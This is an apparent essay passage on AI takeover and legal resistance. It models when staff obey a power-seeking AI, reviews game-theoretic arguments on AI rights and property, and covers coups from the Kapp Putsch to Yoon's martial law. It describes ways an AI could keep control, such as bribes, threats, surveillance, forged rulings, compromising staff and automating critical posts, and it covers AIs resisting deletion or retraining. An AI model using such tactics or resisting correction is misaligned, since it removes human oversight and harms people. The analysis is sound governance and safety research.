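Let *p* be the clerk's estimate of the chance that control holds. On average, obeying is worth 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 8, and refusing is worth −6*p*. Obeying is better when 10*p* − 8 > −6*p*, which is when *p* is above one half.

Suppose everyone at the bank puts the chance at 0.6. Obeying is then worth −2 and refusing −3.6, so the clerk obeys. A supreme court now rules publicly that the AI has no authority over the bank. The court doesn't pay, protect or threaten anyone, but its ruling lowers the shared estimate to 0.4. Obeying is now worth −4 and refusing −2.4, so the clerk refuses.

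This can work even if the clerk does not respect the court, as long as the clerk thinks that some colleagues do, or that colleagues expect others to. A private letter containing the same judgment would have less effect, because the clerk could not assume that colleagues had read it. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a similar theory by the economist Kaushik Basu, in which law gives the officials who enforce it a focal point.

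The change can also reinforce itself. At 0.6 everyone obeys, and seeing each other obey makes them more confident that control will hold. At 0.4 everyone refuses, which makes control look even weaker. A ruling that lowered the estimate by the same amount, but from 0.9 to 0.7, would leave everyone obeying, so rulings matter most while people are unsure who will win. Rulings can also help the AI. If a court recognised its authority, as Pakistan's Supreme Court recognised a coup after twenty days, the estimate might rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and wavering staff would go back to work.

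### Adding machines

Suppose the AI's whole operation has 1,000 posts and needs 600 filled to keep running. If people hold all the posts, the operation stops when more than 400 of them refuse. Now suppose machines take over some posts and never refuse.

| Posts filled by machines | Posts filled by people | People the AI still needs | Share of people who must refuse to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | more than 40% |
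| 300 | 700 | 300 | more than 57% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | more than 80% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | no refusal is enough |

Stopping the operation always takes 401 refusals, but each machine that replaces a person leaves fewer people who could refuse. The first 300 machines raise the share of remaining people who must refuse by 17 percentage points, and the next 200 raise it by 23. With 599 machines, all 401 remaining people would have to refuse, so one loyal worker could keep the operation going.

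Automation also changes what the clerk believes. A ruling might persuade people that four colleagues in ten will refuse, but not that eight in ten will. With 500 machines in place, the ruling that once lowered the clerk's estimate to 0.4 might leave it above 0.5, and people who would have refused a year earlier would obey. The law could therefore lose its influence well before the AI could do without people.

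*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Hadfield and Weingast's point about the peasant similarly implies that when an AI needs 600 people, the rules they enforce against it have to serve the interests of those 600. When it needs only 100, everyone else may lose that protection.

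In the table, machines never refuse, but whether they do depends on how people build them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI systems can permit the kind of human disobedience that helped avoid nuclear war. If developers had built 250 of the 500 machines to stop work when a court orders it, the refusal of 151 people, about 30% of the staff, would be enough to halt the operation.

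The average share can mislead when some people are irreplaceable. Suppose machines fill 600 posts, but only five engineers can repair the transformers that supply the data centres, and the AI needs at least three of them. Three refusals would stop everything, although those engineers are less than 1% of the 400 people still employed. Hundreds of refusals might achieve nothing if they all came from receptionists. Five engineers who know each other can also agree on a plan more easily than hundreds of strangers, but the AI can watch them more closely and has a strong reason to automate their work first.

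### Obedience without legitimacy

The AI can also respond to a ruling by changing the clerk's payoffs. When the clerk's estimate is 0.4, refusing is better for the clerk than obeying by 1.6, so a bonus of more than 1.6, paid in advance, would make the clerk obey. If the AI pays only once its control is secure, the bonus has to exceed 4, because the clerk expects only a 40% chance of receiving it.

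Payment becomes much more effective as the AI needs fewer people. A budget of 960 gives 600 people 1.6 each, which is just enough to make them indifferent. With 500 machines at work, the AI needs only 100 people and can pay each of them 9.6. A clerk who is prosecuted loses 8, so they would take the money even if they were certain that the AI would fall, and a ruling that made its fall seem more likely could not change their minds. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues find in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders put more emphasis on effective public policy when they have a larger "winning coalition", the smallest group whose support they need to stay in power. An AI that needed 100 people would have less reason to govern well than one that needed 600.

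Threats work differently, by raising the clerk's loss from refusing. If the clerk would lose more than 10 instead of 6 should the AI keep control, the clerk obeys even when estimating the chance of that at 0.4. But if the clerk thinks the chance is only 10%, the threatened loss has to exceed 70, because the AI will probably not be there to impose it. A drone that punishes refusal on the spot avoids this problem. Surveillance strengthens threats by catching more of the people who refuse. If the loss of 6 is really a loss of 12 that only half of refusers suffer, perfect surveillance doubles the expected loss to 12, and the clerk with an estimate of 0.4 obeys. Surveillance could also reveal foot-dragging and stop colleagues from planning a refusal together.

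Both methods normally require other helpers. Bank staff have to release the bonuses, and someone has to watch the clerks and punish them. Hadfield and Weingast point out that a state relying only on central force must also police its enforcers, which could make enforcement far more expensive. An AI could avoid this expense by using machine guards, if it could trust them.

Deception can be easier than payment or threats. A forged judgment or a convincing call from a supposed superior may persuade the clerk that an order is lawful. If the clerk then expects no punishment should control fail, the −8 becomes 0 and obeying is better at any estimate above zero. Dragu and Polborn note that human rulers get a similar effect from secrecy and from vague emergency clauses that give illegal orders plausible legal cover. An AI might also publish ten contradictory judgments so that nobody knows which one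 their colleagues believe. Forgery still depends on people caring about real judgments, so the court remains relevant if an AI has to forge its approval.

Another method is to leave helpers with nothing more to lose by obeying. Dragu and Polborn observe that rulers like to appoint relatives and others who will suffer if the regime falls, whatever they do now. In the example, a clerk who expects −8 after the AI's fall whether or not they obey today will obey at any estimate above zero. An AI could put its staff in this position by involving them in serious crimes early. Dragu and Polborn suggest that courts may need to concentrate punishment on crimes committed near the end of a regime, so that compromised officials still have a reason to stop. Promising leniency to those who stop immediately would also give them a reason. A general amnesty would weaken it, because people could keep obeying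 without fear of punishment.

### What the example leaves out

The fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is an assumption. A real ruling might hardly affect what staff expect, or it might cause panic, and experiments on law as a focal point give only indirect evidence about staff who work for an AI.

Real employees also differ. Some would refuse out of conscience whatever the odds. If 250 of the 1,000 were certain to refuse, only 151 of the other 750, or about 20%, would need to join them. Others might admire the AI and obey it even if they expected it to fall. The example also leaves out the harm refusal can do to people outside the dispute. Grid operators who stop work may cut off power to hospitals and heat to their own families, and an AI that ran those services could make any strike against it look cruel.

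The AI in the example gives orders and never negotiates, unlike the AI in models of bargaining with humans. The clerk also decides only once, while the number of machines stays fixed. In practice, the AI could add machines while a case went through the courts. The Privy Council ruled on Rhodesia more than two and a half years after the declaration of independence. If an AI went from 300 machines to 500 during a similar delay, a judgment that had needed 401 refusals from 700 people to succeed would now need 401 from the remaining 500.

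## Models of bargaining between humans and AIs

In the clerk's example, law restrains the AI only through the people who work for it. An AI might also have its own reasons to follow the law, if it could gain more by trading with humans than by overpowering them. Contracts and property titles would then influence its behaviour even if no clerk or soldier refused an order.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this case with game theory. They propose that the law let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Their argument concerns AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would run real risks in a fight. They leave aside low-power AIs, which humans can reliably control, and high-power AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and so have, more or less, a decisive strategic advantage.

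### Why both sides might attack

Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. Suppose the AI has goals the company does not share. The company loses any computing time the AI spends on those goals, so it would prefer to replace the AI with one that better suits its purposes. The AI cannot achieve its goals if the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. Police and other officials would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to treat humanity in general as its opponent. If either side attacked, it would want to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

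Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans do better by attacking whether or not the AIs attack. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs leave them alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack. The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented and only their order matters. That order follows from assuming that attackers have the advantage over defenders and that a fight destroys more when both sides attack.

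Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted could help in some cases. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it less harshly. The AI would prefer obeying to attacking only if the right were worth more than 1,000 to it. The right must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they would do better to stop exploiting the AI, which would then be free to attack. Giving up 1,500 meets both conditions if humans start with 5,000, but no amount does if they start with 3,999. AIs would also have reason to doubt that such a right would last, because it would benefit them only at humans' expense.

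A treaty in which each side promised not to attack would fail because, if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

### What contracts change

Courts can enforce small bargains because a breach leaves the courts intact. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a seller who owes goods and a buyer who owes money.

| | Neither performs | Only one performs | Both perform |
|---|---|---|---|
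| No enforceable contract | 1 each | 5 for the one who cheats, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| Enforceable contract | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |

Without a contract, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so sensible people do not trade. A contract makes a party who cheats owe damages and legal costs, so both do best by keeping the agreement. An AI could make a similar trade, such as inventing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Under present law, the customer could withhold the computing time, and the AI's owner could take whatever the AI earned.

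A bargain is worth 3 and an attack is worth 5,000, but the players can attack only once and can bargain many times. After 1,667 bargains, each has earned 5,001, so peace is more profitable for both than attacking, even though no court could enforce a promise of peace.

This result depends on the model's assumption that a successful attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that could keep its past earnings would compare 5,000 with what it could still earn from trade, and would stay peaceful only while it expected at least 1,667 more bargains.

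The example also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. But if the players discount heavily enough, no number of rounds will suffice. If each bargain is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At one bargain a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would attack however long trade could continue. A 20% yearly chance that trade would end, perhaps because the AI no longer needed human work, would have the same effect. The exact threshold depends on invented payoffs, but in any version the AI's restraint depends on the trade it still expects.

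Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had something to sell to one another and could also hurt one another, so the evidence is weak evidence of how an AI would act if it needed nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them.

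### What a war would cost

The AI must also consider the damage a war would do. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side's expected share from fighting is therefore 40% of the original total. Both would do better under any settlement that gives each more than 40%, and they can bargain over the 20% that peace saves.

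If the odds favor the AI more heavily, a settlement may still be possible, but it would be much worse for humans. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2% of resources. The AI expects 93.1% of resources from fighting and humans expect 4.9%, so humans could get at most 6.9% by negotiating. If the AI is certain to win and war destroys nothing, it expects to get everything by fighting and has no reason to settle.

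Salib and Goldstein concede that neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade would restrain an "arbitrarily powerful AI", and that if the first AIs humans considered for rights were high-power, granting rights would make no difference. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore what it would lose in a war. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave factories and chips intact, and work before humans who were losing could destroy what the AI wanted. Humans could increase an AI's losses from war by preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. An AI might then bargain because it feared losing the chips, rather than out of respect for law.

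Granting rights could also help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or upgrade themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. They could deter an AI that had property and customers to lose, but regulators would have to catch the breach while they could still punish the AI.

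### The charge that law is irrelevant

Salib and Goldstein devote a section of their article to the objection that law has no influence of its own. Realists in international relations argue that states follow international law only when it suits them, because no world government can enforce it. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) makes the related argument that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms and concern for their reputations, with little help from law. In its extreme form, the objection implies that AIs will get contract rights anyway if they are as valuable as the model suggests, and that the law will only record the result.

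Salib and Goldstein reply to the realists that the people who deal with AIs do not live in anarchy. Domestic law influences AI companies, their users, and the police who would enforce either an owner's rights or an AI's contracts. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law, even to keep the peace. A company is unlikely to give an obsolete system its own bank account unless the law requires it. They think law could even have some effect on the deployment of soldiers at home during a severe conflict with AIs. They reply to the argument from Ellickson that informal norms work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, whereas an economy full of AIs would involve vast numbers of dealings between strangers. They think it would be foolish to assume that the right arrangement will appear when needed, because legal change is slow.

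This reply supports the second position only while the outcome still depends on people. Salib and Goldstein's fallback argument applies to the AI directly. Even if law cannot change what either side gains from peace or war, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if long-run trade is worth more than 5,000. In an assurance game, each side prefers peace if the other will keep it, but prefers to attack if the other is about to. The main danger is then mistrust, which giving AIs rights could reduce by showing that humans intend to trade, just as a public ruling in Hadfield and Weingast's model shows buyers what to expect of each other.

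The payoffs determine how much reassurance an AI would need. Let *V* be the value of long-run trade to the AI, and *q* its estimate of the chance that humans will keep the peace. Trading is worth *qV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is better when *q* is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

| Value of long-run trade to the AI | Lowest chance of human peace at which trading is worthwhile |
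|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

A legal signal therefore matters most when trade is worth only slightly more than conquest. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more, in which case an AI would risk trading even if it thought humans would probably attack. They accept that a signal would matter more if the payoffs were closer, if the players did not know each other's payoffs, or if they doubted each other's rationality.

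Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights as soon as AIs can benefit from them, well before AIs become dangerous. Humans could take a weak AI's labour without paying, so choosing to pay would be a costly and more believable sign of good faith. They also reassure humans that the rights would not stop them from uniting against AIs after an attempted takeover. That might worry a law-abiding AI, because it could lose its rights for what another AI did. The American statutes against AI personhood send the opposite signal to the one Salib and Goldstein recommend.

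### When an AI would still hire people

Trade can restrain an AI only if humans have something to offer it. AIs might buy land and materials from humans for a while, but once those were sold, humans would have only their labor left to offer, and AIs may eventually do every job more efficiently than people.

Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage matters as well as efficiency. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less than others do by doing it. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would give up $500 in legal fees by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty.

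An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity than time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, every hour a chip spends steering a repair robot is an hour it does not spend finding primes. Humans can maintain the servers without using AI chips, so the AI would rather hire them and pay with something it can produce with little chip time, such as a vaccine formula. A more capable AI would give up more primes by doing repairs itself, so it could have more reason to hire people.

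The argument fails if energy is the scarce input, because people need energy to live. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy to repair a server, while feeding, housing and transporting a technician for the same job takes 5. If energy limits how many primes the AI can find, hiring the technician wastes 4 units. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors instead, which could make chips the main constraint again.

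Even when chips are scarce, comparative advantage shows only that human work would be useful to the AI, not that the AI would pay for it. If the AI could force technicians to work, it would compare their wages with the cost of guarding them and repairing any sabotage. Comparative advantage also would not protect people whose work the AI did not want. If the AI needed five transformer engineers, it would have a reason to keep those five alive, but that reason would not extend to anyone else.

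### Property when human work is worthless

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, argued that law could protect humans even if they were no longer useful to robots. He compared deciding what robots to build with choosing a country to live in. People who had to emigrate would look for good trade and little theft, rather than judge the inhabitants by surveys of their values. Once robots were vastly more capable than humans, the choice would resemble deciding where to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law with humans as with each other.

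*Prefer law to values* does not explain why robots would use one law for both humans and themselves. Hanson's later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look and behave differently. It argues that others need only be similar enough to humans to use these methods. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, agrees that people can live with others who want different things for themselves. But it argues that an AI that wanted humans to get what they wanted would be far better for them than one they had to trade with. Even if that is right, people might still need law if developers failed to build such an AI.

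Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs might use one law for everyone because secure property is a focal point. Owners respect each other's property because each expects the others to do the same. If a group of AIs took everything humans owned, every AI would wonder whether it might be next. Investment and work would suffer, and even the AIs that had gained from the seizure would find less to buy.

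Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. They refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but in Assadi's view mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Assadi's historical evidence is Bolshevik Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40% under a policy of mass confiscation, although war also caused much of the decline.

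Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi thinks this would protect humans who did no work and lived entirely on what they owned. It would also protect them from AIs that were collectively much stronger than humanity, as long as those AIs needed secure property among themselves.

AIs would have less reason to keep the existing system if they could agree on a different focal point. Assadi considers three:

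- **Only one superintelligence has property rights.** No other agent remains that could draw a lesson from the seizure, so Assadi accepts that this AI would have no practical reason to respect human property.
- **Only entities with superhuman coordination have property rights.** Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate well enough to do without the existing system. They might still hide information and fail to bind their future selves, and an AI built jointly to enforce an agreement could contain a back door. Large differences in sophistication need not lead to seizure either: Amazon does not take the property of a person selling ice cream on a beach.
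- **Only AIs have property rights.** Assadi sees no reason for AIs to unite against humans if different kinds of AI work in organisations with people. Denying AIs any rights, however, would give them a common cause.

All this depends on AI progress being gradual enough for AIs to join the existing economy before they outgrow it. In January 2026, Assadi gave a personal estimate of a 5 to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without a matching increase in chips. The estimate is based partly on figures for returns to research effort that Assadi calls extremely noisy. Assadi thinks the danger is greatest if a separate and far stronger society of AIs suddenly encounters humans.

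In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans are in much the same position as other Americans, whereas humans might produce nothing. He said AIs could take property from owners who did no useful work and leave other owners alone. Assadi answered that AIs also become obsolete, so an AI with savings would not want a rule that owners lose everything once nobody needs their work. He added that even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might fear a strike by weaker ones. Filan replied that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

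### Hens' eggs and a city of mice

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief. AIs could agree not to touch each other's machines while treating human land as unclaimed. They might also trust each other without law, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them. Humans could not take part in such arrangements because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

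*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* asks readers to imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. The human residents are supposed to obey. The page predicts that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power, though nobody could say when or how. The arrangement would not last because the law would give control to creatures that could not understand or defend it.

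Defenders of property can reply that people, unlike hens and mice, have taken part in human property law, and that AIs might spend years buying from them, working for them and suing them. Many human owners are also unable to defend what they own. A wealthy person with advanced dementia, for example, still has legal title to a house, and neighbours usually respect it. But relatives and officials protect that title partly because they could develop dementia too, whereas AIs might not see human weakness as something that could happen to them.

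AIs might also be able to leave humans with nothing without breaking the law. A vastly more intelligent trader could persuade people to sign valid contracts that gave away everything they owned. Even an AI that cared about human welfare might prefer to redistribute wealth, since it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution that existed when it took power. So even if contract and property law survived, they would not guarantee that today's owners kept their wealth or that people in general did well.

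Existing property could also survive because developers trained AIs to obey national law, among other rules. A chief executive who wanted a company's AI to serve the executive alone would need help from staff, some of whom might resign or alert the government. If the executive had to bring officials and business leaders into the plan, they might insist on keeping the system in which they were already rich. But an executive could appoint loyal staff or change the AI's rules in small steps, and the whole company might go along. This route depends on whether developers can make an AI law-abiding and on who controls the developers, rather than on bargaining.

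### Which premises decide the dispute

The number of independent AIs matters most. Assadi and *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* both imply that a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage and no rivals would have no practical need for property rights. Salib and Goldstein's argument could still apply, but only while the AI wanted human labour or feared serious damage in a war. In either case, humans would have some practical power over it. Bargaining models therefore give little reason to think legal recognition alone would restrain such an AI.

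If several AIs wanted law among themselves, the question would be whether they could exclude humans without making their own property less secure. The historical record is worse for Assadi's argument than the Alaska example suggests. Assadi argues that the United States harmed its own interests by removing the Cherokees in the 1830s, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. But settlers did not generally conclude that the government would take their farms next, because they could see which people it was dispossessing and knew that they were not among them. "Humans" would be an equally clear category for AIs, and safer for them to exclude than "owners who no longer work", which might one day include them.

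Shared ownership could make it harder to separate human property from AI property. If AIs held shares in the same companies as people, or had lent money against human-owned land, seizing human property would also damage some AIs' assets. The AIs could try to compensate each other, but they would first have to agree on what each had lost. Shared ownership therefore seems a better defence of human property than the hope that AIs would identify with humans.

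AIs' incentive to take human property also depends on how much humans own. If humans owned 90% of everything, AIs could increase their holdings tenfold by taking it. If humans owned 1%, AIs would gain only about 1%, and might not think that worth even a small risk to their own property rights. The mouse city is so unstable partly because the mice own most of it, and Hanson's retirees might be safer if they owned only a small share.

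Shared ownership takes years to develop, and granting rights shows good faith only while humans can still refuse to grant them. If an AI gained decisive control within months, neither shared ownership nor a grant of rights would have had time to influence what it did.

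## Past seizures of power: case histories and statistics

The bargaining and coordination models use invented payoffs, so they cannot show how often a ruling or a vote turns clerks and soldiers against a usurper. Past seizures of power provide some evidence. The five cases below differ in whether the law favored the usurper and in who refused to cooperate.

### Germany, March 1920: the Kapp Putsch

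The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army after the First World War. In February 1920 the government ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, sent the brigade into the capital instead. It occupied the government district on the morning of 13 March, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. The legal government could not defend itself because nearly all its generals refused to fire on fellow soldiers. Most of the cabinet had fled before the brigade arrived.

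In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) described hiding the metal stamps of the Chancellery, where he was a senior official, in his overcoat. He remembered how unconvincing decrees had looked without them after the revolution of 1918. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that Gustav Bauer was chancellor under the constitution, which he had sworn to uphold. The man objected that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser, yet had gone on to work for Friedrich Ebert, now the president. Brecht replied that the Kaiser's last chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, whereas nobody in Bauer's government had told them to work for Kapp.

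Kapp also failed to get money. Lüttwitz had promised the soldiers higher pay, but the central bank would not honour a payment order from the "not authorised" Herr Kapp, according to Körner's *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* (2023). Ehrhardt, whose men could have taken the cash, said he was no bank robber. As with the bank in the data centre example, the people with the weapons needed somebody else's signature. But the bank's refusal worked only because Ehrhardt was unwilling to use force.

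Meanwhile, a call for a general strike had gone out in the names of the Social Democratic ministers, and up to 12 million people joined it. By 15 March Berlin had no trams, gas or electricity. According to Swarthmore College's database of nonviolent campaigns, Kapp could not find typists when he wanted to publish a manifesto. His government threatened strike leaders and pickets with death, but the strike kept spreading. On 16 March British officials announced that Britain would not recognise Kapp. A battalion in Berlin mutinied that night, and on 17 March the city's security police demanded his resignation. He left office that day, less than five days after taking it.

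Brecht seems to have refused more because Kapp's takeover was illegal than because he expected it to fail. At seven in the morning the government had fled, the army would not fight for it and the strike had not begun, so he had little reason to think that Kapp would lose. But he published the story 46 years later and may have remembered himself as more resolute than he was. Otto Meissner, an official in the president's office, hedged by travelling with letters of recommendation from both sides and showing whichever suited the people who had stopped his car. Körner writes that conservative politicians declined posts under Kapp because their careers would have been over if he failed. Officials in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp.

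Many of the strikers were defending a republic that had given workers more power, and some in the Ruhr went on to fight for a communist one. GHDI, an online archive of documents on German history, credits both the Berlin ministry officials and the strike with defeating the putsch. The constitution established which chancellor the officials should obey, and it probably helped them predict what their colleagues would do. It is much less clear that the officials' refusal to obey the putschists would have defeated the putsch without the strike.

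Prosecutors won only one conviction, that of Traugott von Jagow, Kapp's interior minister. He argued that he had merely claimed the same right to revolution that the republic's founders exercised in 1918. The court replied in December 1921 that a successful revolution gives a state a new foundation, which the law of treason then protects. Pakistan's Supreme Court used much the same test in *Dosso*.

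### Germany, 1933: the Enabling Act

Adolf Hitler tried to seize power by force in 1923 and failed. On 30 January 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg lawfully appointed him chancellor, and by March his government had suspended civil liberties and was holding thousands of opponents. Hitler also had a private army of stormtroopers, some of whom now served as auxiliary police. The regular army did not intervene.

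The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 let the cabinet make laws without parliament. It needed a two-thirds majority because it changed the constitution. The Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, according to *The Enabling Act*, a page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). GHDI's *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* explains that Hitler was 31 votes short until he persuaded the Catholic Centre Party to support him. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it. German judges did not challenge it, and USHMM says they regarded the government as legitimate.

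Senior officials who had refused to work for Kapp in 1920 served Hitler's government in 1933. Arnold Brecht, an official whom Hitler's government dismissed within days, thought the legal position explained much of the difference. Officials could support the constitutional president by refusing to obey Kapp, but the president himself had appointed Hitler, so refusing to obey Hitler would have meant defying the president too.

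Cabinet minutes, however, suggest that officials began giving in to Hitler because they saw that he was gaining power. O'Byrne's *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins* follows Franz Schlegelberger, the top official in the justice ministry. On 7 March Hitler demanded the execution of Marinus van der Lubbe, who was accused of setting fire to the parliament building, although arson carried only a prison sentence when the fire occurred. Schlegelberger objected that no civilised country punished people under laws made after the act. At a meeting on 15 March officials were clearly dropping their objections, and on 24 March Schlegelberger presented a draft law that allowed the execution. The Enabling Act cannot have caused the shift seen on 15 March, because parliament had not yet passed it.

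O'Byrne argues that such adaptation was normal. Civil servants trained under the Kaiser had also helped to establish the republic in 1918 and 1919, so shared ideology cannot fully explain why they helped the Nazis. Ministries tend to adapt to survive, and their staff keep working. This weakens Brecht's explanation but does not refute it, because in 1918 the outgoing chancellor had told officials to serve the new government. Kapp had no such authorisation and lost their cooperation. He was also far weaker than Hitler, who led the largest party and faced trade unions weakened by mass unemployment.

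The Reichstag's vote for the Enabling Act in March 1933 was partly a coordination game. Ermakoff, in *Ruling Oneself Out*, compares it with the French parliament's transfer of full powers to Marshal Pétain in July 1940. He argues that members of each parliament aligned their positions with one another, and that coercion, miscalculation and ideology are incomplete or misleading explanations of why they surrendered their powers. After the vote, anybody who wanted to resist on legal grounds had lost their obvious rallying point. Legal form probably made Hitler's takeover easier and faster, although his government had used arrests and intimidation to obtain it.

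### South Korea, December 2024: martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. As the elected commander-in-chief, he could send orders through the normal chain of command. A decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it.

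*South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers broke through the blockade to vote. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and at about one in the morning all 190 voted to end martial law. The soldiers then began to leave. Yoon backed down at about half past four, six hours after announcing martial law.

This case is the best evidence for the second position. The vote was public, it had a fixed legal consequence, and it came when the troops did not know what other units would do. Officers also had reason to fear punishment, because South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for a coup in 1979 and a massacre of protesters in 1980. The risk of punishment also restrains staff in Dragu and Polborn's model.

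The soldiers had hesitated even before the vote, so it was not the only reason they held back. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out and that they had not done so. Some soldiers did not know their mission, and parliamentary staff and citizens physically blocked their way. An armed force can also prevent a legal decision by keeping people from making it. A valid resolution needed 151 votes, a majority of all members, and the Assembly would have fallen short if the troops had kept another 40 lawmakers out.

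Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, his bodyguards blocked them. Before a second attempt on 15 January, the investigators warned the guards that they could be prosecuted and lose their pensions for obstruction, and most of them stood aside. Yoon had not changed his orders, but the guards had seen him lose his powers and better understood the risks of obeying him.

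The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Kim reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. In February 2026 a lower court had sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, and EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the death penalty instead.

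On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced another of former president Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He had received it for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. The court also gave his defence minister 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence 10. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026) reports that in November the top court upheld Yoon's acquittal on charges of lying at his former prime minister's trial.

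All these rulings came after Yoon had lost practical control, just as most of the Pakistani and Grenadian judgments against usurpers came after the usurpers had lost it. The rulings did not defeat him, but they may influence officers who receive a similar order in future.

### Myanmar since 2021: mass refusal

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, three months after the party it opposed won a landslide election. The constitution, which the army had written, allowed the president to hand power to the commander-in-chief in an emergency. Soldiers detained the president, and a vice-president whom the army had chosen signed the order in his place. The elected lawmakers declared this illegal and later formed a rival government, so people had two competing claims to legal authority to choose between.

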